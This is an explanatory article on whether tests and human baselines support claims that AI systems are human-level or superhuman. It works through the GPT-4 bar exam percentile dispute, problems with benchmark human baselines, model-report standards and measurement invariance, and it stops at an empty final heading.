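# Measurement validity in claims that AI systems match or exceed human performance

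## What a claim of human-level performance asserts

Developers and researchers call an AI system "human-level" when it equals a stated group of people on a stated measure under stated conditions, and "superhuman" when it does better. Both terms depend on a human baseline, which is the measured or estimated performance of a group of people on a task, used as a reference for the system's score. The baseline represents a reference population, such as all adults, practising lawyers, or everyone who sat an exam in a particular month. Measurement validity concerns whether the scores justify the conclusions people draw from them.

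### The bar exam claim of 2023

In one well-known example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) reported that the company's new language model showed "human-level performance" on most of the professional and academic exams it was tested on. The best-known result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for lawyers used by many US states. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

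Human candidates take the exam over two days, for twelve hours in total. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, with under two minutes for each. The other half come from six essays and two longer tasks, in which candidates draft a legal document from a supplied file. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, tested GPT-4 on every part and found that it scored 297 points, one fewer than the company's figure. That is a passing score in every state that uses the exam, since their pass marks range from 260 to 273.

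A percentile, unlike a fixed pass mark, depends on who else is in the comparison group. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI cited no source for placing GPT-4 at the 90th. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a likely match in a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, on which a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile. February is an odd choice because most people who sit the exam then have failed it the previous July, and they tend to score lower. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with about 282 in July.

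Martínez then set the same GPT-4 score against other groups of people:

| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February sitters (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July sitters (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts. For first-time takers, Martínez built a model that assumes scores follow a bell curve around a mean of 287.6, with a spread inferred from New York's pass rate. In the model, 62% of first-time takers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. The bottom row excludes those who failed, which leaves GPT-4 ahead of 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. (The abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the model's value for a score of 300.) The exact figures depend on the model's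 assumptions, but the direction does not, because GPT-4 is the same in all four rows and a given score ranks lower in a group with fewer weak candidates.

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its rank among bar candidates does not show what AI can do in law today. Stanford Law School's more recent *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that in nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, 16 law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors 75% of the time. The answers were to forty questions of the sort that first-year students ask about contracts, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The people, tasks and scoring all differ from those of the bar exam, so the two results can't be used together to measure AI's progress in law.

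### The parts of the claim

A claim of human-level performance has six parts: a system, a sample of tasks, a score, a group of people, the conditions under which each side worked, and a wider ability that readers infer from the result. Headlines usually mention only the system and the ability.

The system being tested includes the prompt as well as the model, because the instructions that come with a question affect the answer. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions, it got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers on this half of the exam, a wider gap than the one between July sitters and those who passed.

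Whether a model appears to match or exceed human performance can depend on which tasks are tested. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared language models with top human scorers on Indian legal exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the past top scorers on all four multiple-choice exams, by an average of 14 to 25 points on three of them. On the written papers, however, each of five graders gave it a lower total than the human scripts.

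Scores on written work also depend on the marker's judgement. In the study by Katz and colleagues, two of the four researchers agreed on marks for GPT-4's bar essays, using sample "good" answers from state bars as a guide, and asked peers to check a selection. Official graders train on a detailed rubric and practise on a common set of scripts until their marks agree. Martínez calculates that if the essay score were nine points too high, GPT-4's true rank on the written half would be the 24th percentile of first-time takers instead of the 42nd. The pass itself is much less in doubt, because GPT-4's overall score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark.

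Even after choosing which people to compare against, researchers must choose how to summarise their performance. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers eight models and 42 students who wrote Thai bar exam essays. It reports that two models and 15 students passed, and remarks that the models could be described either as level with the median student or as below the human pass rate. However, the individual scores it lists put three models above the pass mark, at 20, 20 and 16 out of 30. With only eight models, that one extra pass raises their pass rate from 25% to 37.5%, slightly above the students' 35.7%.

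GPT-4 took the exam under different conditions from human candidates. Candidates receive each essay question whole, but Katz and colleagues split the questions into parts and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time, lightly reworded, because trials had shown that this produced fuller answers. Candidates also sit the exam without books, whereas a model trained on a vast body of legal text can, as Martínez puts it, effectively take it "open-book". There is good reason to discount the model's memory when comparing its legal reasoning with a candidate's, but not when judging how useful it would be in an office.

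The last part of the claim is the ability inferred from the result. Illinois Tech's press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), issued the day after GPT-4's release, presented the result as proof that an AI program can "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". OpenAI had been more careful. In the same abstract as the bar exam claim, it wrote that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real-world scenarios. The inference from exam marks to legal work may be correct, but it needs evidence beyond the marks.

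### Constructs and validity

Nobody can observe anxiety, reading comprehension or legal competence directly, so testers infer them from test results. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

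Their example is a test that correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. A claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator then finds that scores agree with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety reading. Scores also have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

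Several kinds of evidence bear on such a reading, and the bar exam can illustrate each:

- Content validity: the questions are a fair sample of the knowledge and tasks that a new lawyer needs.
- Predictive validity: people with higher bar scores later do better in practice.
- Ecological validity: the exam resembles the setting of real legal work, with its clients, incomplete facts and time to look things up.
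- Convergent validity: bar scores agree with other measures of legal competence, such as supervisors' ratings of drafted contracts.
- Discriminant validity: bar scores do not simply follow something else, such as typing speed or a knack for multiple-choice tests.

On content, Martínez objects that the exam covers general rules that are not the law of any one state, and that practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions. These objections apply equally to human candidates. A problem specific to GPT-4 is that its bar result does not match its results on related tests. Half of the bar exam is writing, yet OpenAI reported far lower ranks on other writing tests: about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, and between the 8th and 22nd on Advanced Placement English Literature, an exam for high-school students. Those tests reward different kinds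 of writing and draw different candidates, so the mismatch is not conclusive, but it is a reason to doubt that a 90th-percentile bar result reflected a general skill in written argument.

Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid in itself: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People draw several inferences from a bar exam score. A licensing board uses it to decide whether a graduate may practise. That graduate typically has at least seven years of higher education, so the exam does not have to cover everything a lawyer needs. A software buyer who reads the same score as evidence that a model can handle a case cannot rely on any such background. The first inference can therefore be sound and the second unsound, even when the questions and marking are identical.

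Coaching is an example of the same point within a single group of people. Cronbach and Meehl use an earlier distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's thinking at school and coaching that improves only the test result. A test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if the second kind of coaching can raise its scores, however reliable those scores are.

Their definition of a construct refers to attributes of people, but AI evaluation researchers have since widened it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, defines a construct as an unobservable attribute or trait and gives a perceived AI capability as the example. The wider definition leaves open whether evidence from human test takers also applies to machines.

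### Three strengths of claim

"GPT-4 performs at human level on the bar exam" can mean at least three things, and each asks for more evidence than the last.

The weakest is that the system scored higher on these items than a given group did. Here the multiple-choice result was solid. Katz and colleagues found 75.7% of answers correct, against roughly 68% for recent human candidates, and Martínez repeated the test fifty times and got 75.6%. What can go wrong at this level is mostly procedural: careless marking, an unsuitable comparison group, or test questions that were already in the training data. (OpenAI checked for the last of these and reported none of the bar questions there.)

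A stronger claim is that the system does this kind of work better than people do. Because this claim covers a whole class of tasks, most of them untested, it needs content, ecological and predictive evidence. The press release made a claim this strong based only on exam results. Blind comparison of answers to students' questions is closer to the actual work, at least for tutoring in contract law, although a professor's preference for an answer doesn't measure how much a student learns from it.

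The strongest claim is that the system has the ability that the test measures in people, such as legal reasoning rather than just the ability to score well on a legal reasoning exam. This claim requires the test to have construct validity for the system. A person who explains the rule against hearsay correctly in an essay can probably apply it to new facts, and examiners rely on such links between skills without testing each one. These links may be different in a model. A system could also do the work very well without having the human ability, so doubts about this claim do not automatically count against the two weaker ones.

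### Human-level and human-like

"Human-level" is easily confused with "human-like". *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reserves "human-level" for matching or exceeding people's accuracy on a task, and uses "human-like" for a qualitative similarity to people, with the same patterns of error and uncertainty and the same spread of answers found across a population. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use can be human-level without being human-like. The reverse may also occur, if a program is less accurate than people but makes errors and is uncertain in the same places they are.

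A model can match a benchmark's official answers and still disagree with people's judgements. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to judge items from nine common benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning, which give each item a single official answer. On average, participants' responses agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, worse than guessing. A model that reproduced every official answer on that task would look superhuman but would disagree with the participants more often than not. For such subjective judgements, Ying and colleagues want benchmarks to use the full distribution of human responses. They do not ask the same of theorem proving or protein structure prediction, where copying people's mistakes would serve no purpose.

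Researchers disagree about how far a human baseline can support any of these claims. Some argue that comparisons with people are sound when investigators measure the human baseline properly. Critics reply that a test made for people does not measure the same thing in an AI system, because it lacks measurement invariance. A test has this property if it gives the same distribution of scores in every group at the same level of the construct. Others defend human comparisons as useful for tracking and forecasting AI progress.

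## The view that comparisons are sound when the human baseline is measured properly

Many critics of "superhuman" claims accept comparisons between AI systems and people but object that evaluators measure the systems carefully and the people carelessly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this case for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They consider human baselines vital for anyone interpreting test results, including policymakers, but judge existing methods "neither sufficiently rigorous nor sufficiently well-documented" to measure differences in performance robustly. They use measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to derive a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They then condense the framework into a checklist, apply it to 115 baselines, and identify shortcomings in how researchers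 produced them.

On this view, the bar exam dispute arose from a fixable mistake. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with an unrepresentative group of candidates, and Martínez could correct the comparison by choosing a better group. How far the view holds depends on how many of the problems with human baselines can be fixed in the same way.

### Designing a test that is fair to both sides

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe what a careful baseline involves, starting with bad examples. One claim that a classifier had beaten people at labelling images rested on a single human annotator. Other studies did not report how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, or how much their scores varied.

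Their first principle is to design the task around the differences between human and machine cognition. People get tired, forget things and bring a lifetime of knowledge, while an image classifier never tires and knows only what it learned in training. Whether to remove such a difference depends on the research question. Fatigue belongs in a study of who is better at a long, exhausting task, but it distorts the result of a study of who learns better from one example.

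The second principle is to give people and machines the same trials or, where people cannot complete them all, a subset with the same mix of difficulty. The third is to follow standard practice in experimental psychology. Researchers should run a pilot to check that the instructions are clear and the pay is fair, recruit people who represent the intended population and are not on the research team, shuffle the order of trials, include questions that catch inattentive participants, and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

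Cowley and colleagues tried this on one-shot learning, recognising a new kind of object after seeing it once. Their baseliners (people who attempt a task so that researchers can compute a human baseline) studied five classes of object with five pictures of each, saw a single picture from a sixth class, and then sorted six more pictures into the classes. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so that nobody could draw on past experience, and the classes had letters instead of names. Blurred reminder pictures stayed on screen during the sorting because the study was not meant to test memory. The analysis covered 134 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid about $15 an hour. Fifty of them responded to each of the 200 trials.

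| Accuracy | Easy trials | Hard trials |
|---|---|---|
| People, class seen five times | 94.6% | 71.9% |
| Algorithm, class seen five times | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| People, class seen once | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Algorithm, class seen once | 54.4% | 36.7% |

On hard trials the algorithm was almost eight points ahead of people for the classes it had seen five times and nearly 34 points behind for the class it had seen once, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Because the controls removed the benefit of everyday knowledge, the study cannot show whether people or the algorithm are better at recognising things in everyday settings. The controls were also imperfect. Cowley and colleagues concede that some participants may have just matched new pictures to the blurred reminders.

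Most of these controls restrict the human participants, because the machine they were compared with was a narrow classifier. With large language models, part of the imbalance favors the machine. These models have been trained on far more text than any participant has read, so a fair comparison may now mean giving people a search engine and more time.

### An audit of two language benchmarks

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines human baselines that were measured with much less care. They come from SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension based on Wikipedia articles. The best systems at the time outscored people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD. The audit shows where well-known human baselines came from, but it is no guide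 to what AI can do today because those systems are long obsolete.

| SuperGLUE task | People | Best system | Items people answered | How evaluators combined answers | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | majority of five | $23.75 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 | majority of five | $17.00 |
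| MultiRC (questions on a paragraph) | 81.8 | 89.6 | all 166 | majority of four | not given |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 91.7 | 96.4 | all 10,000 | not given | $3.60 |
| WiC (same sense of a word in two sentences?) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 | average of four | not given |

People answered only a sample of the items on seven of the ten tasks, while the systems answered every item. Pay varied more than sixfold. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low wages reduced human scores on ReCoRD, which is plausible, but nobody reran the task at higher pay to check.

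They also found mistakes in the answer key. For one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A BoolQ item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the listed answer is "true", although the passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A careful reader loses points on such items, but a system trained on thousands of similar ones may learn the key writer's quirks.

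There is some evidence that this happened. Declerck and colleagues cite an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, that kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed. This shifted the comparison in people's favour by more than three points on average. Some shift is expected, since choosing items on which people agree is likely to raise human scores. Stronger evidence is that on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clearer items than on the full set.

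### How many items, and how many people

The BoolQ result shows how much the number of items matters. If people get a proportion *p* of *n* items right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 89 right out of 100, that is about 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 83% to 95%. The best system's 92.4% lies inside this interval, so these figures do not establish that the system was better than the workers.

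A larger sample of about 325 items, with the same accuracy, would have reduced the margin of error to 3.4 points, the size of the gap between the workers and the system. On RTE, where people answered 500 items, the interval runs from about 91.5% to 95.7%, and the best system's 96.0% falls just outside it, even though the gap there is smaller. These intervals reflect only the chance involved in which items people were given, and a different set of workers might also have scored differently.

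The 89% on BoolQ is also not the score of any one person, because it comes from a majority vote. The effect of voting can be large. On WiC, another task with two possible answers, four annotators averaged 80%. Suppose that five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

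"Human performance" is then 80% if it means a single person and 94% if it means a panel. A system that scored 90% would exceed human performance by the first standard but fall well short of it by the second. Applied in reverse to the BoolQ panel's 89%, the same formula gives about 74% for a single worker.

People's mistakes are rarely independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose everyone gets the same half of the questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the rest. Individuals still average 80%, but a panel of five deciding by majority vote reaches only 84%. Voting can even lower the score when the answer key is doubtful. Declerck and colleagues gave 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three of them.

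Either an individual's score or a panel's can be a suitable baseline, depending on the decision being made. A company deciding whether a system could replace one annotator needs the individual's score, while one that already pays five people to vote needs the panel's. SuperGLUE's row of human scores mixes the two. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's answers, which would let readers calculate either.

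Newer benchmarks have the same ambiguity. The ARC-AGI tests consist of abstract visual puzzles, and the leaderboard lists human scores of 98% for the first version and 100% for the second. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 98% came from one person who attempted all 100 tasks. For the second version, the benchmark's own technical paper implies that the human score should be about 53%. A system that scored 70% on that version would be well below the leaderboard's human score but well above the one implied by the paper.

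### SimpleBench and the shrinking gap

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and it includes many trick questions. Its developers looked for questions that people with a high-school education answer better than leading models do. Their human baseline is 83.7%, from nine participants. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a description by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls the figure provisional and notes that the participants saw only some of the 213 questions.

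An earlier version of the page reported that people had outperformed all 13 models tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7%. By November 2026 the developers had crossed out "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models" and the statement that people outperform every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. Newer models had passed the human baseline by then. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard on September 8, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

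Tabbit adds that each participant answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if the nine people were equally able, the 95% interval for their average score would run from about 79% to 89%, and real differences between them would widen it. Claude Fable's 81.9% and Claude Fable 5.1's 86.6% both fall inside that interval. The old claim that people were ahead of Claude Fable therefore had as little support as a new claim that Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead of people in general would have. The claim that people were ahead of o1-preview was better supported, because no plausible error in a sample of nine could close a gap of 42 points.

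### What model reports tell the reader

Readers can make this sort of calculation only if evaluators publish the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, in which AI companies describe how they tested a new model. The standard covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Companies cite the results when judging how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs.

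STREAM sets a minimum and a full-credit standard for each item. To meet the minimum, a report with a human baseline must state the number of baseliners, their qualifications, a summary of their scores, the time they were allowed and the resources they could use, such as the internet. For full credit, it must also state how they were recruited, a measure of statistical uncertainty, any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, the incentives offered, and how long people spent on a typical question.

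A company may leave out the human baseline if it explains why. McCaslin and colleagues expect two kinds of good reason. Testing people may be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or it may be uninformative, for instance because weaker models already score far above experts. The report must then include another point of comparison, such as score thresholds agreed by a panel of specialists.

Tired or poorly motivated experts in a human baseline make a model look stronger than it is. That helps a company advertise its product, but in a safety test for weapons knowledge it overstates the danger, so the company has its own reasons to want the experts to do well.

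*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test. Eight of those 16 earned full credit in at least one report, and no report met the other seven criteria. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

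The comparison has limits. All three reports came out before the standard did, and the three researchers who graded them had helped write it. The researchers also chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

The Gemini report gave no human scores for its chemical and biological tests, only those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, but not how any of them compared with people. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, which made the results look much more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

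Their correction also has a flaw, which they disclose. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini only had to pick a single answer. This difference in format can change scores substantially. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when they had to find all the correct ones. Part of Gemini's apparent lead over virologists may therefore come from taking an easier test, a problem similar to the mismatched items in SuperGLUE.

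### Cost, and baselines that models soon pass

The practical objection to measuring human baselines properly is the price. To illustrate good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues invent a study in which 15 experts with doctorates have up to eight hours each at $200 an hour. If they all used their full time, the bill would be $24,000 before bonuses. The imagined mean score is 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so even at that price the interval would span about 20 points. In practice, Cowley and colleagues could not afford to test people in person, and paying a decent wage limited how many trials they could run.

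Paying for a human baseline may also provide only a few months of useful comparison. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6 Astra* that ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 99.9% on it. OpenAI reported that the model had also beaten a human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity".

A human baseline is still accurate after a model passes it, because people's scores have not changed. McCaslin and colleagues value this stability because it makes human scores a better fixed reference point than the latest leading model. A developer who compares each model only with its rivals can always report a modest improvement, even as models across the field become dangerous. But once models pass a baseline, it no longer helps distinguish one strong model from another, and paying for more experts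 makes little sense.

Good records also keep a baseline useful for longer. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many times people played and solved each game. People solved one game in two of 12 plays and another in nine of 13. Readers can use such figures to check whether a model has beaten a typical player or only done well on the games that people also find easy.

An inexpensive human baseline can still support a narrow claim. Nine people were enough to show that o1-preview was far worse than ordinary adults at SimpleBench's questions, and 100 BoolQ items were enough to show that the best system roughly matched a panel of five workers. Neither baseline could support a ranking of people and machines that scored a few points apart, and a reader who knows the sample size can see that.

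This defence relies on people claiming no more than their evidence supports, but they often claim more. SimpleBench disclosed its small sample in the same sentence as the score, yet its subtitle referred to "everyday human reasoning" in general. Some decisions also require a stronger claim. A well-documented sample of nine students is little help to a company that must judge whether a model knows more than virologists about handling a dangerous pathogen. The company has to pay for a baseline from virologists or use another threshold.

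Even a large and expensive sample would show only how well people do on the test. Cowley and colleagues distinguish performance (what a person or machine does on a task) from competence (the knowledge and ability behind it). They describe their framework as necessary for comparing people and machines but not sufficient to make the comparison fair. A study that follows it could show that virologists score 40% and a model 60% under the same conditions, without showing whether the model's score reflects the kind of knowledge that the same score would indicate in a virologist.

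## The view that tests made for people do not measure the same thing in AI systems

A model may outscore virologists under identical conditions on a test written for virologists. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that such a score cannot by itself show that the model has the trait the test measures in people. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

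People who hold this view object to using human tests to make claims about a model's traits, such as intelligence, personality and reasoning. They accept that the tests can reveal something about what the model can do.

### How a human test gets its meaning

Psychologists build a test in stages, which Sühr and colleagues illustrate with a personality questionnaire. The designers start from a theory, here that five traits (the "Big Five", including extraversion and open-mindedness) account for much of how people differ. For each trait, they write items whose answers it should influence, and they give the items to a sample of the intended population, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They then use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables behind many correlated answers, to see which items go with which trait. After revising the items and repeating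 the process, they can use the questionnaire to score individuals and predict behaviour within that population.

Agreeing with "I am someone who is inventive" counts as evidence of open-mindedness because of how people in the sample answered, not because of the wording alone. No language model was in the sample, so a model's answers may relate to the trait differently. A model may also not have the trait at all, since the theory describes differences between people who have bodies and social lives.

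Tests of ability have the same problem. In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room, watches Anne move it, and then has to say where Sally will look for it. Ying and colleagues point out that psychologists designed the test to find out when children start to understand that other people can hold false beliefs. A language model's training data probably included the test and its answer, and the model may pass by using its skill with language instead of reasoning about beliefs. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) similarly argues that a good bar exam result predicts competence in a law student because the exam's designers made it for human candidates.

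### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues describe a person's answer to a test item with a simple equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on the item and ξ is the person's level of the trait, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept α is the expected score when ξ is zero. The factor loading λ is how much the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit. The noise term ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading a word.

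For measurement invariance they use a 1993 definition by the psychologist William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of scoring at or below any value. The vertical bar means "given that", y is a level of the trait, and g is the test taker's group. The equation means that once we know a test taker's trait level, knowing their group does not help predict their score. It has to hold at every trait level and for every group. In the item model, it holds if α, λ and the distribution of ε are the same for all groups.

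A hypothetical example shows what happens when it fails. Suppose the equation describes the score on a whole test, with no noise. For people α is 50 and λ is 10, while for a model α is 65 and λ is 5, perhaps because the model can answer many questions from memorised text. If a person and the model both score 70, the person's trait level is (70 − 50)/10 = 2 and the model's is (70 − 65)/5 = 1.

| Score | Trait level of a person | Trait level of the model |
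|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 | 3 | 3 |
| 90 | 4 | 5 |

The score overstates the model's ability at 70 and understates it at 90. Showing that measurement invariance fails is therefore not enough to show that the model is less able than its score suggests.

Researchers could correct for the difference if they knew α and λ for both groups. But to estimate them on a common scale, they would need independent evidence of the trait in models, or some items they had reason to trust in both groups. Metric invariance is a weaker property that requires only λ to be the same. A ten-point gap between two models would then represent the same difference in the trait as a ten-point gap between two people, but a model and a person who both scored 70 could still have different levels of the trait.

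### A personality test given to GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues compare factor loadings for one item, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure open-mindedness and little else. The human loadings come from a published sample of 470 people. To get loadings for GPT-4, the researchers gave it the 60-item questionnaire 100 times, at a setting that lets its answers vary between runs.

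| Trait | Loading for people | Loading for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The square of a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation for people and about 6% for GPT-4, whose answers are related just as strongly to neuroticism. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the loading as an ordinary correlation, the 95% interval for GPT-4 over 100 runs is roughly 0.06 to 0.43, well below the 0.60 for people.

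A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the human loadings describe differences among 470 people, whereas GPT-4's describe differences among 100 runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the answers might also vary for reasons unrelated to personality. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, as one would expect from an individual with settled views. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. The alternative, treating each model as an individual, requires a representative sample of models, and researchers have not agreed on what one would look like.

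The result shows how to check whether a personality test works for a language model, though it does not prove that such tests fail for all models, especially not current ones. Many studies instead compare average scores, which is a much easier check to pass. Human averages on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of normal and reverse-scored items, a model that always answered 4 would average 3, so its scores would look human even though it had no personality.

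Evidence about behaviour is more useful. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and others of tests for sexism, racism and morality. The models' rankings on these tests did not hold on related tasks, so a user who relied on such a test to choose the least prejudiced model could choose the wrong one.

### The wider critique of benchmarks

Many benchmarks were never human tests, but similar doubts apply to them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 position paper by Raji, Bender and colleagues, compares them to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to display everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark consists of particular data and a particular scoring rule, so it cannot stand for an ability as broad as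 "language understanding". Adding a human baseline does not fix this, because it comes from the same limited set of questions. They object mainly to describing benchmarks as general, and do not deny that benchmarks are useful.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues, a team of 29 experts, examined how often benchmark developers address such doubts. They reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and the reviewers accepted even an argument that the design captured users' intentions as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A human baseline appeared in 32.4%, so most articles gave readers no basis for calling a model human-level.

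These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how a human exam can mislead when developers reuse it for models. The competition bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A student who can solve such a problem can usually solve it with larger numbers too, given enough time. Language models of the period struggled with larger numbers, so their AIME scores were weaker evidence of general mathematical ability than a student's would be.

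Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with different labels measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them, excluding four on which the models' scores were too similar and four with formatting problems. They ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Rankings on a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark often agreed as closely as rankings on two benchmarks with the same label. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, rankings should agree more closely within each label than across the two.

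BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, appeared to measure reasoning more than bias. One question asks who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that the passage does not say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Other benchmarks' labels were more accurate. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers intended.

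The overlap between reasoning and knowledge does not prove that they are one ability in language models. Larger models with more training may be better at both, just as older children are taller and have bigger vocabularies. Desai and colleagues say they did not correct for this kind of general ability. They also tested only models, so the study cannot show whether the same benchmarks would separate the two abilities in people. Still, the overlap is a reason to distrust a claim that a model has surpassed people in reasoning specifically, because the benchmark may not isolate reasoning even among models.

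### Scoring above people on a disputed answer key

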